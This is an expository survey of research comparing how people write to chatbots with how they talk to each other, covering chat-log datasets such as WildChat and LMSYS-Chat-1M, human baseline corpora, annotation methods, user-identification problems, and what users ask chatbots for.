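# How people talk to chatbots compared with how they talk to each other: evidence from real user logs

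## Chat logs and the human conversations they are compared with

A chat log is a record of a real conversation between a user and a chatbot, a program built on a large language model that replies in ordinary written language. The companies that run chatbots keep most of these logs private. But since 2023, academic groups have released several large collections, which researchers have used to study whether people talk to chatbots the way they talk to each other.

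*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) quotes a prompt (a message a user sends to a chatbot) from a collection of shared conversations. A ChatGPT user wrote "give the movement/function of the following muscles in short sentences each", with no greeting, "please" or explanation. A chatbot would normally answer this in full within seconds. If the same person asked a colleague, the wording would probably be closer to "Sorry to bother you, could you remind me what these muscles do when you have a minute? A line for each is plenty." The colleague might ask what it was for, mix up two of the muscles, correct the mistake, and mention having once failed an exam on them.

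Researchers can count most of the differences between those two exchanges. They look at what people ask for and how they word it, including politeness markers, which are words or forms (such as "please", thanks or a hedge) that soften a request or show regard. They measure accommodation, a speaker's shift towards the partner's way of speaking. They look for repair, a turn (one message from one speaker) that corrects a misunderstanding. They also look at emotion, private confidences, and how readily the chatbot agrees with or flatters the user.

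Older research gives some reason to expect the two requests to be more alike than the example suggests. In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are machines, a thesis known as "computers are social actors". *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) lists politeness, reciprocity and stereotyping among these rules. In one experiment, Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate it. People gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a second computer did.

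Reeves and Nass studied the computers of the 1990s, which mostly showed fixed lines of text, so any social behaviour came from the human. A language model thanks, apologises and picks up the user's own words, which might strengthen people's habit of treating computers socially. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, similarly suspects that earlier chatbots disrupted the unconscious routines of conversation because they often replied incoherently, and that fluent ones let those routines run. But many people now use chatbots every day, whereas Nass's volunteers used their computer for one session, and familiarity could just as easily make people less polite. Only records of real use over several years can show which effect is stronger.

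### The logs

Most of the comparisons rest on WildChat. Its makers offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website, with no OpenAI account needed, in exchange for permission to publish users' conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes one of the site's consent pop-ups: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and contains just over a million conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, about half of them in English. Each comes with a rough location and a scrambled version of the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Researchers can use matching addresses to guess that two conversations came from the same person, but a whole office or university may share one address. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), researchers set aside 677,000 conversations from a later release because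 their addresses looked shared.

That later release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025 and, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), adds GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o1. The public version is smaller than the name suggests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that it has 3.2 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones, and that nine in ten of those that remain are with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. The data are also repetitive. In the same paper, removing exact duplicates, conversations already in the first release and everything not in English left about a million conversations, and a filter for repeated seven-word strings reduced those to 248,000.

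Some of the repetition has a known origin. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) identifies more than 200,000 transcripts that probably came from somebody running an automated agent through the free site, and a large block of near-identical requests for prompts to use in Midjourney, an image generator. Raw counts of what users do in WildChat-4.8M therefore include automated activity, so it matters which release a study used. This isn't always obvious. Mitiaeva and Xiao link to the first release, but 8.5% of their sample comes from GPT-4.1 Mini, a model released in 2025, so they must have used the later one.

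*LMSYS-Chat-1M* is older and covers a shorter period. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected its million conversations on their own free website between April and August 2023, from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors could talk to one model or send the same prompt to two side by side, either choosing the pair themselves or letting the site's Chatbot Arena pick two and hide their names. Every visitor had to consent by accepting the terms of use. The site offered 25 models but defaulted to Vicuna, an open model. One version of Vicuna accounts for 490,712 of the conversations, and GPT-4 for 7,304. The log's evidence on how chatbots answer therefore largely describes Vicuna, though its evidence on how users write should apply reasonably well to other chatbots.

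WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M also differ in content. Zheng and colleagues found that coding and software were the most common topic in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They also found batches of prompts that shared a template, which they suspect came from scripts. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) plotted samples of both logs on one map in *WILDVIS* and found more creative writing in WildChat and odd clusters of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

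Users of both sites agreed in advance that others might read what they typed, and some may have typed differently as a result. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by collecting conversations that users had made public after finishing them. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude all let users turn a finished conversation into a public web page. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for the addresses of such pages and downloaded 142,808 conversations, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 came from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. The conversations average 4.6 exchanges (a prompt and its answer), compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.6 in the public WildChat-4.8M. The drawback is that users chose which conversations to show. Their consent is also weaker than that of WildChat's users, because people who share a link make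 a page public without being asked about research. Yan and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details.

Conversations entered these logs only if the user found a special website or pressed "share". The companies' own records have no such filter, and Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had indirect access to some of them for *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. Anthropic drew a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, on free and paid plans, between 25 April and 9 May 2026, and removed the fewer than 5% that broke its usage policies, leaving 249,834. The outside researchers never saw the conversations, but they wrote 17 questions to ask of each one, such as how polite the user was or how much was at stake in the task. Anthropic put these through Clio, an internal tool in which a language model answers the questions and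 sorts the answers into groups. The researchers received 891 groups, each with a size, a short description and tables relating it to the other questions. They can therefore say how common something is in ordinary use of Claude.ai, but they cannot follow a conversation from one turn to the next or reread a doubtful case. A similar restriction applies to *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which mainly studies Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It repeats its analysis on WildChat because nobody is allowed to release the Copilot log.

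### The human baselines

The rate of "please" in WildChat is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers compare it with the same rate in a human baseline, a collection of conversations between people. None of the available baselines closely resembles a chat log.

For *Topical-Chat*, Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to chat in pairs. The partners received reading material, typically a Washington Post article with some Wikipedia passages and fun facts from Reddit, and had to chat for at least 20 turns before they could submit the conversation. This produced about 11,000 conversations on subjects such as films, sport and music, which were chosen from what people had said to earlier chatbots. These conversations are hard to compare with chatbot prompts because neither partner wants anything from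 the other. Most prompts are requests, and much of the softening in ordinary conversation occurs in requests, while remarks about a topic need little of it.

Mitiaeva and Xiao chose Topical-Chat and tried to design around its faults. They measure the gap between the two speakers within each collection and compare those gaps, rather than comparing the level of a feature in WildChat with its level in Topical-Chat. This removes differences between the collections that affect both speakers equally. They also checked that conversations stay on subject about equally well in both collections, and that their main results keep the same direction after allowing for topic changes and turn length. But the chatbot is both a machine and the helper in the conversation, and separating the effects of the two would require a baseline with a human helper. The chatbot turns in their sample are about sixteen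 times as long as the matching turns in Topical-Chat, but a human expert answering a stranger's questions would presumably also write more than the stranger and sound more authoritative.

*The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) contains 930,000 two-person dialogues from public chat channels where people help strangers with Ubuntu, a free operating system. As many as 20 conversations can run at once in a channel, in a single stream of messages. Lowe and colleagues separated them by the usernames people put at the start of a message, tracing each first reply back to the question it answered if that question was no more than three minutes old. They discarded questions that got no reply. A chatbot replies to nearly everything, so comparing its logs with this corpus means comparing all of its exchanges with only the human ones that got a reply. The messages in the corpus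 are also very short, averaging ten words, and everyone in the channel can read them.

The human conversations with roles most like those in a chat log are in MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. One paid worker plays a tourist told to find, for example, a hotel and a train, and another answers as the booking service. The dialogues match chat logs well, except that the worker playing the tourist isn't planning a real trip and so has less reason to get annoyed or explain their circumstances than someone who is.

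For *DailyDialog*, Li, Su and colleagues (2017) copied 13,118 dialogues from websites where learners practise English and ran a spelling corrector over them. Papers often describe the dataset as everyday talk, but it contains no recorded conversation. The speakers are characters, such as a customer and a salesman, or two students discussing their summer holidays, and the dialogues probably show people as more courteous and orderly than they are. Researchers value the dataset because three experts labelled every line by hand for its purpose and emotion, agreeing 78.9% of the time. Blevins uses DailyDialog and Ubuntu together, which is sensible because a quirk of language-course dialogue is unlikely to turn up in a technical support channel as well. But both are in English, so they offer no direct check on what Blevins finds in WildChat's other languages.

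### Measuring a million conversations

Deng and colleagues built a search tool for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M because nobody can read a million conversations. They intend it for exploring the data, not for final counts.

The simplest way to get a count is to use a word list. Blevins uses Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts common words into categories such as pronouns, articles and negations. Mitiaeva and Xiao use a published software package to find 32 politeness markers, and divide each count by the length of the turn. A word list applies the same rule to every collection, and anyone can rerun it, but it doesn't distinguish who is addressing whom. If a user pastes in an email for correction, a "please" in the email counts the same as one meant for the chatbot. Dividing by length also distorts the rate when a user pastes in a document. One "please" in a ten-word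 prompt gives a rate of 0.1, while the same "please" above a pasted document of five hundred words gives about 0.002. People seldom paste documents into a chat with another person, so these errors mostly affect the chatbot logs.

Word lists can't capture some qualities of language. To measure moral language, Mitiaeva and Xiao use a trained classifier, a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score each turn between 0 and 1 on five moral values. It scores "You have to give respect to get respect" at 0.97 for authority. Two classifiers with the same purpose can disagree a good deal. When Yan and colleagues ran two standard detectors of toxic language on the chatbot replies in ShareChat, one flagged 1.6% and the other 3.2%.

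Many of the newer studies rely on a model annotator, a language model that labels conversations according to written instructions. It can handle categories that depend on context. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used one to decide whether a user's next message accepts the chatbot's answer, asks for grounds or disputes it, and applied it to 489,283 messages from ShareChat and WildChat-4.8M. How far to trust such labels depends on how well they have been compared with human judgement, which varies a lot between studies.

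Yan and colleagues had two people sort 100 English messages by topic. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After they settled their differences, the model matched their labels 82% of the time. Biswas and Lin had one person review 200 messages that the model had labelled as checking and 200 that it had labelled as challenging. This person agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. These figures estimate how often a label is right when the model assigns it, but not how many cases the model missed. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that a single reader can't show whether two people would apply the labels in the same way.

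The check behind the Claude.ai figures is weaker. Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each of their questions, and the model at first agreed with them 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until it agreed every time on those same conversations. Agreement on the examples used for tuning does not measure accuracy, and even ten out of ten on new conversations would not rule out an error rate of one in four. They then ran the questions over 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but checked only whether the answers spread across the categories, which wrong answers could also do.

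Šekrst and Karlić checked their labels the most carefully. They compared two models with four human annotators on 100 prompts and found them similarly accurate. They then reviewed every label in their final set and corrected those they disagreed with. Checking every label by hand limited the set to 2,000 prompts, and a reviewer who sees the model's label first may hesitate to change it.

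## Whose conversations the logs record

Finding fewer polite words in WildChat than in a collection of human conversations wouldn't be enough to show that people are ruder to chatbots than to each other. WildChat's users may not write the way most chatbot users do, and the human conversations may differ from WildChat in ways that have nothing to do with machines. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. For example, even a perfectly representative chat log would be a poor match for conversations between strangers discussing films on Mechanical Turk.

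### WildChat's users and other chatbot users

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) suspect that the people recorded in their *WildChat* log were unusually technical. Their chatbot ran on Hugging Face, where programmers share machine-learning models, and links to it circulated on Reddit. Free access without an account would also attract people who couldn't get ChatGPT elsewhere. About 30% of the IP addresses in the first release are in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

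*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped 11,905 people who used Copilot between April and September 2024 by the number of days they were active, and had a model label the purpose and subject of each conversation in both logs. They measured the difference between the logs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. WildChat was closer to the Copilot users active on 26 days or more (0.26 for purpose and 0.19 for subject) than to those active on ten days or fewer (0.34 and 0.28). Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat overrepresents heavy, proficient users.

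The gap looks even wider for individual subjects. Programming makes up 5.1% of conversations among Copilot's least active users and 8.9% among its most active, but 14.5% among WildChat's least active. For creative writing, the shares are 3.5%, 6.4% and 21.6%. At least on these two subjects, WildChat's least active users differ more from the typical Copilot user than Copilot's most active users do.

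It is hard to say how much of this is due to the people, because Bing Copilot belongs to a search engine, where anyone would be more likely to look things up. Towards the end of the study period, simple factual lookups made up 49.2% of Copilot conversations and 16.6% of WildChat's. Some Copilot users typed the name of a website just to get there. The Copilot sample also covers only the English-language interface.

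Comparing the logs with ChatGPT itself removes some of that difficulty. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's own categories to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat-4.8M. They labelled 61.1% as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's worldwide figures. The user wanted the chatbot to produce something, rather than answer a question or just chat, in 74.8% of the Australian conversations, compared with 39.8% worldwide. But the work-related share within WildChat ranged from 40.9% in a British sample to 83.8% in a Chinese one, so a log's mix of countries can affect its totals as much as its recruitment does. Ma and colleagues rightly call the comparison descriptive.

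Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, got their chat logs from users instead of the company. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories and donate them, which produced 138,231 conversations. They accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. In WildChat-4.8M, about 95% of users have a single conversation, and only 837 out of 2.6 million would have qualified.

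They then drew 300 of those 837 at random. The two groups averaged similar numbers of conversations per person, 418 in WildChat and 461 among the donors. But WildChat conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6.0 for donated ones. The average time from first message to last was 0.4 hours in WildChat and 16.6 hours among the donors, presumably because some donors returned to an old conversation days later, which is harder on a site without accounts. Anyone who uses WildChat to study how a conversation develops, for example how the speakers adapt to each other or recover from a misunderstanding, therefore has unusually short conversations to work with, even from its most devoted users.

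The donors are also unrepresentative of the public. They came from Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, and 61% were men. All were regular chatbot users willing to share their histories, and anyone who wanted to keep conversations private could have declined to take part or deleted a few before donating.

### Addresses, scripts and power users

Karnam and colleagues' figure of 95% seems to conflict with Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that WildChat has many heavy users. This is partly because a "user" in WildChat is normally a hashed IP address, the scrambled number described in the previous section.

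One person can have many IP addresses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that somebody who chats at home, in a café and at the library appears as three users, and Zhao and colleagues found addresses changing in the middle of a conversation. People can also share an address, and *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) estimates that each address it identifies as massively shared serves at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

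Researchers have tried several ways to identify individual users more accurately. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) combines the IP address with the browser details and language settings that WildChat also records. This separates some people who share a connection, but still counts a person with two devices as two users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* merges addresses in the same state or region if they sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. This can merge two people who pasted in the same popular template. Hicke and Tomlinson discard any address with more than 161 conversations as probably shared. The WildChat users whom Karnam and colleagues sampled averaged 418 conversations, so this cutoff must also remove some real enthusiasts, and the two papers describe rather different groups of users.

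None of these repairs is possible for LMSYS-Chat-1M. As *RAW* (2026) notes, its public release contains no user identifier and no timestamps.

Automated traffic distorts the user count further. The number of conversations per day in WildChat-4.8M jumps repeatedly after September 2024, as does the number of addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson traced much of this to templates, which they define as identical 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the public release. The most frequent include instructions to translate recipe ingredients into French, decide whether a text is a job advertisement, and describe a film in Russian.

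Most of these requests start a new conversation, often from a new address, so they look like a huge number of one-time visitors. The first release of WildChat has about five conversations per address, while the full later release has 1.8, according to Karnam and colleagues. The 95% figure therefore probably overestimates how many people tried the site once and left. Hicke and Tomlinson avoid most of the problem by excluding all data from September 2024 onwards. Removing only the templates cut the spikes by more than half but still left implausibly many users.

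Researchers who keep the later data can mistake a script for a social trend. In the Australian conversations, the share that Ma and colleagues label as self-expression, a category that includes greetings and chitchat, stays mostly below 10% until late 2024 and reaches 60% in June 2025. They suggest that people were growing more comfortable having personal conversations with chatbots. But the most common template in WildChat-4.8M instructs the model to play a playful character in a gaming group's chat, and a model annotator could easily label the resulting output as chitchat. The greetings and chitchat in the Australian data average 1.05 exchanges per conversation, almost exactly what a script that opens a new conversation for every message would produce. People who want company usually reply at least once. Ma and colleagues didn't remove templates, so their data can't show which explanation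 is right.

Real people can distort a percentage in the same way if they use a chatbot enough. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 users, 980 hold two conversations each and say "please" in 10% of them. The other 20 are power users, who produce a large share of the log. They hold 100 conversations each and say "please" in 90% of them. The log has 3,960 conversations, and "please" appears in 196 + 1,800 = 1,996 of them, or 50%. But if each user counts equally, the rate is (980 × 10% + 20 × 90%) / 1,000, or just under 12%. Both figures are correct, but 50% is the share of all conversations that include "please", while 12% is the average rate across users.

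The 50% is also much less certain than a sample of 3,960 suggests, because half the data come from 20 people. Without five of them, it would have been 45%. Differences of this size occur in practice. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that the share of fiction in the English part of WildChat falls from 34% to 7.1% when each user contributes only one conversation. The per-user figure is usually the right one for a claim about how people talk to chatbots, but its accuracy depends on how reliably users can be told apart.

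### Writing for an audience

Karnam and colleagues argue that WildChat's consent screens create an observer effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone may be watching. The donors in their own study had written most of their prompts before anyone asked for them.

There is some direct evidence that people type differently when others might read it. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who shared one chatbot account and could read each other's conversations. This affected which subjects they raised, how they phrased their messages and how much detail they gave. Some opened a separate free account for private questions. But they knew the people who might read their messages, which probably inhibited them more than an unknown researcher who sees no names would.

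Anonymity could also have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a site without registration attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. WildChat might therefore contain both too few confidences that could identify the writer and too many sexual stories. Comparing WildChat with the donated histories can't show how large either effect is, because the donors differ from WildChat's users in so many other respects. Anonymity probably has less effect on habits that people barely notice, such as their use of pronouns and articles, than on their choice of subject.

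### How the interface changes what people type

Even the same person would write differently on different sites, for example in the length of their prompts. The published figures for prompt length use different units, so the large differences between them may be misleading.

| Log | Length of a user's message | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 295.6 | tokens, mean | Zhao and colleagues |
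| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 69.8 | tokens, mean | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat-4.8M, sample | 594.9 | probably words, mean | Search Arena paper |
| Search Arena | 57.1 | words, mean | Search Arena paper |
| EduWild, end users | 9 | words, median | EduWild paper |

WildChat's messages are about four times as long as those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes (296 tokens make roughly 220 English words). Some of the gap arises because the counting method splits Chinese and Russian into more tokens, and only 53% of WildChat is in English, against 78% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Much of the rest is probably due to users' different purposes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) observes that people came to the LMSYS site to test models, often with short trick questions, while WildChat's users brought longer instructions for work they wanted done.

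Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 24,069 conversations with chatbots that search the web. The service was a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena website, so the two tabs probably drew similar visitors. Prompts in the search tab leaned towards facts and everyday decisions, and those in the ordinary tab towards programming, problem-solving and creative writing. Within the search tab, factual lookups averaged 17.2 words and other prompts 66.7. Miroyan and colleagues also attribute the tenfold difference in prompt length from WildChat to what users wanted. They don't restate the unit for WildChat, but it is presumably words. Their sample comes from the whole public release of WildChat-4.8M, including templates, which all open with 500 characters of fixed instructions, so scripts probably account for part of the difference.

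The shortest messages, with a median of nine words, come from *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 900 conversations that the intended users, mostly college students, had with 35 chatbots set up by teachers. This median can't be compared directly with a mean of 57 words, because a few pasted documents raise a mean but barely change a median. Still, students had good reason to write short messages, because the teachers had already given the chatbots a median of 500 words of instructions. A ChatGPT user has to explain the task in the prompt. Five chatbots produced 56.4% of the conversations, so the figure also depends heavily on a few courses.

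Speech may matter as much as layout. Karnam and colleagues used a model to classify exchanges, and found that users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges and 13.7% of other exchanges by that measure. People may save personal conversations for voice, or using voice may make conversations more personal. Either way, a text-only log like WildChat leaves out a setting in which people are more sociable.

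Logs also differ in ways that subject and length don't explain. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to guess which of seven collections a conversation came from. It saw only the users' words, with giveaways such as the placeholders for removed names deleted. It was right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 14%. They then compared pairs of collections, selecting conversations so that both had the same mix of subjects, tasks, types of follow-up and lengths. Accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%. If two chat logs are still this easy to tell apart after matching, matching a chat log to a human corpus on the same features will not make them equivalent.

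### What makes a human corpus a fair comparison

A difference between a chat log and a human corpus might come from the machine, or from any of several other things that differ along with it:

- **Role.** A chatbot's user asks and the chatbot helps, whereas two people chatting about films are equals.
- **Task.** Zhao and colleagues classified 61.9% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as help with writing. People rarely ask a colleague to write a whole story on the spot, so the most common use of WildChat has hardly any human counterpart.
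- **Length.** A longer message has more room for a hedge or an apology.
- **Genre.** Textbook dialogues, technical support and paid small talk each have their own manners.
- **Date.** The Ubuntu and DailyDialog collections appeared in 2015 and 2017, and habits of typing have changed since then.

Mitiaeva and Xiao compare the gaps between speakers within each corpus, which removes the effect of genre when it is the same for both speakers. Suppose a user's underlying rate of hedging is *u*, the chatbot's is *c*, and a formal genre adds *k* to both. The gap is then (*u* + *k*) − (*c* + *k*) = *u* − *c*.

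Subtracting one speaker's hedging rate from the other's removes the effect of genre only if genre adds the same amount to each rate. If a formal genre instead doubles both rates, speakers with 2 and 1 hedges per hundred words go to 4 and 2, and the gap grows from 1 to 2 although their relationship has not changed. Comparing ratios would solve that problem, but neither method removes a confound that affects only one speaker, such as the chatbot's role as helper.

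The remedy also changes the question, because a wide gap in WildChat may mean either that people write differently to chatbots or that they write as they would to a person and the chatbot writes unusually. To find out whether people change how they write, researchers need to compare similar people making the same kind of request to a chatbot and to a person.

An experiment could separate the effect of what people believe about their helper from the effect of how the helper behaves. Participants would bring a real request, such as a letter to improve, and type it into a chat window. The researchers would randomly assign half of them to a human helper and half to a language model. Within each half, they would tell some participants that the helper was human and others that it was a model. All helpers would follow the same instructions, with the same length limit and the same delay before each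 reply, since an instant answer of 400 words would reveal the machine. The helper hasn't written anything before the participant's opening message, so any difference in politeness there must come from what the participant believes. Later messages would show what the helper's behaviour adds.

Several studies have built parts of this design. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), some participants talked to a chatbot, some to a person, and some to a chatbot they had been told was a person. This partly separates the effect of the actual partner from the effect of who participants think they are talking to, but no group talked to a person presented as a chatbot. Of the participants who were told the chatbot was a person, the researchers analysed only those who believed it, and people who are easily convinced may write differently from others.

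Researchers need to check what participants believe about their partner, because instructions don't guarantee that belief. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a description game with a human, an ordinary GPT-5, or a GPT-5 told to write briefly and use analogies as people do. Afterwards, 84% of those with a human partner thought their partner was human, compared with 59% of those with the humanlike model and 12% of those with the ordinary one. The humanlike instructions also shortened messages to about the length human pairs used, so researchers can control at least that confound.

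People who choose a chatbot may differ from those who would rather ask a person, and chat logs contain only the first group. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) addressed this by asking participants which partner they preferred, then giving some their choice and others the opposite. Human and AI listeners had the same instructions and five minutes of text chat. Assigning partners this way in an experiment on how people talk would show whether those who prefer chatbots talk to them differently from those who prefer a person. Participants would still know that they were in a study, so the results would be a better guide to how much the partner changes the way people talk than to how often they say "please" at home.

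## What people ask chatbots for

Researchers sort prompts by topic, by speech act (what somebody does by saying something, such as asking, promising or thanking) and by user intent (what the user wants the exchange to achieve). One WildChat user typed "What if Arya was a Lady?", about a character in the television series *Game of Thrones*. The topic is a television series, and the speech act is a question, just like "Who wrote this song?", but the user seems to have wanted the chatbot to make up a different story rather than state a fact. *AI Fiction in the Wild* gives this prompt to a model that labels prompts, as an example of a request for fiction.

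OpenAI sorts intent into three categories, which other researchers have borrowed. OpenAI (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or advice, "doing" as having ChatGPT perform a task, and "expressing" as neither. An annotator could label the Arya prompt "asking" based on its wording or "doing" based on its likely purpose. Annotators see only the text, so any figure for intent includes some guesses about what people had in mind.

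### Requests and small talk

Almost everything people write to ChatGPT is a request of some kind. Šekrst and Karlić sorted 1,000 publicly shared English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025. Directives, which try to get the listener to do something, including answer a question, made up 97.7% of the 2023 prompts and 98.4% of the 2025 prompts, a difference small enough to be chance. The rest were social remarks such as greetings, thanks and "I'll see you later".

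These percentages are so high partly because the definition of a directive is broad. "I need this song translated" counts as a directive, and so do pasted lyrics with no instruction. The only other category is for remarks that just keep up social contact, so a long message about a bad day doesn't clearly fit either one. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* has a category for such messages, called expressing, which covers personal reflection, exploration and play and makes up 11% of use. The samples differ too, since Šekrst and Karlić studied conversations that people had chosen to publish, and few people publish conversations about their bad days. Requests clearly make up most use, but 98% is probably near the top of the plausible range.

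Šekrst and Karlić had no conversations between people to compare with. In the best-known study of what people talk about among themselves, published in 1997, Robin Dunbar, Marriott and Duncan listened in on conversations in relaxed settings such as university cafeterias. Roughly two-thirds of the talking time went to social topics, mainly personal relationships and experiences. People spent very little time asking for or giving advice.

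*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify a representative sample of consumer ChatGPT use. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of that use, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages.

The real difference is smaller than the gap between 1.9% and two-thirds. Dunbar's team observed people at leisure, and the same people would have made more requests at work. The two studies also categorize conversations differently, Dunbar's by subject and OpenAI's mostly by the kind of help requested. If someone asks ChatGPT how to word a message to their sister after an argument, OpenAI may classify the request as writing, while Dunbar's team would have classified it as talk about a family relationship. Some of the gap is surely real, though, because a user and a chatbot have no friends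 in common and so there is little point in gossiping.

People sometimes ask chatbots for practical help with subjects they also discuss with friends, such as politics. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT users in the United States, found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. Of those, 53% concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concerned society at large. When friends talk about politics, they probably talk more about society at large than about their own affairs.

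### Why the logs disagree

Published figures on what people use chatbots for vary widely. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh) found requests for fiction in 34% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release (195,271 of 573,453). A model classified each conversation from its first three exchanges. The researchers checked the model against their own labels for 300 conversations. Of the conversations it labelled as fiction, 97% were fiction, and it caught 94% of those the researchers had labelled as fiction. Labelling mistakes therefore can't explain such a high figure.

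Health and medicine was the most common subject in the Rutgers data, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and of making images. The data come from a panel of 73,852 people who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A model was used to assign one main subject, from a list of 28, to each of 3.4 million conversations by the adults in the panel, based on the user's side alone.

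Practical guidance is the most common type of request in OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is regularly updated and covers messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical guidance now makes up 28.1% of requests and coding help 4.6%. Information seeking accounts for about one message in five (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*), roughly the same share as writing.

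| Data | Period | Unit | Number of categories | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, English (*AI Fiction in the Wild*) | April 2023 to May 2024 | conversations | fiction or not | fiction, 34% (the only subject measured) |
| WildChat-4.8M, Australia (Ma and colleagues) | April 2023 to July 2025 | conversations | 7 | writing, 33.2% |
| US panel (Rutgers University) | July 2025 to June 2026 | conversations | 28 | health and medicine, 10.2% |
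| Consumer ChatGPT (Rijo) | latest figures, October 2026 | messages | 7 | practical guidance, 28.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the categories. OpenAI's "practical guidance" combines health and self-care with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. For the same users, health could easily be the largest of 28 narrow subjects and practical guidance the largest of seven broad ones. A subject's share also depends on how broadly it is defined. When Rutgers counted every conversation that touched on health, including emotional support, the share rose from 10.2% to 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of that larger group, or about 4% of all conversations.

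OpenAI's categories obscure fiction more than health because they split it up. Writing a story counts as writing, role play counts as self-expression, and thinking up a plot could count as practical guidance. Gupta and colleagues instead counted anything imaginative or "not grounded in real-world facts". When Ma and colleagues applied OpenAI's categories to Australian WildChat conversations, the label for writing fiction covered only 8.5%. That share is low partly because the label is narrower, but also because their version of WildChat contains many automated requests and leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which include about a third of the fiction in the first release.

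OpenAI also counts messages, while the other three sources count conversations. In the Australian data, conversations about health and self-care averaged 3.13 exchanges and translations averaged 1.35. If a log had equal numbers of the two, the health conversations would contain 70% of the messages. Counting messages therefore gives more weight to subjects that people discuss at length, such as advice, than to quick tasks such as translation.

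The differences remain even when the categories match. In the Australian data, 13.9% of conversations were asking, compared with 42.1% in the worldwide OpenAI figures that Ma and colleagues used. If asking conversations were twice as long as the others, counting messages instead of conversations would raise the Australian figure only to about 24%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who used WildChat and what they used it for.

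In WildChat, 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, which explains the much lower per-user share of 7.1%. Fiction is rarer still in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection for studying what users think while talking to chatbots. Fiction and fan fiction make up 0.1% of its conversations, compared with 5.5% for health and medicine and 9.0% for travel.

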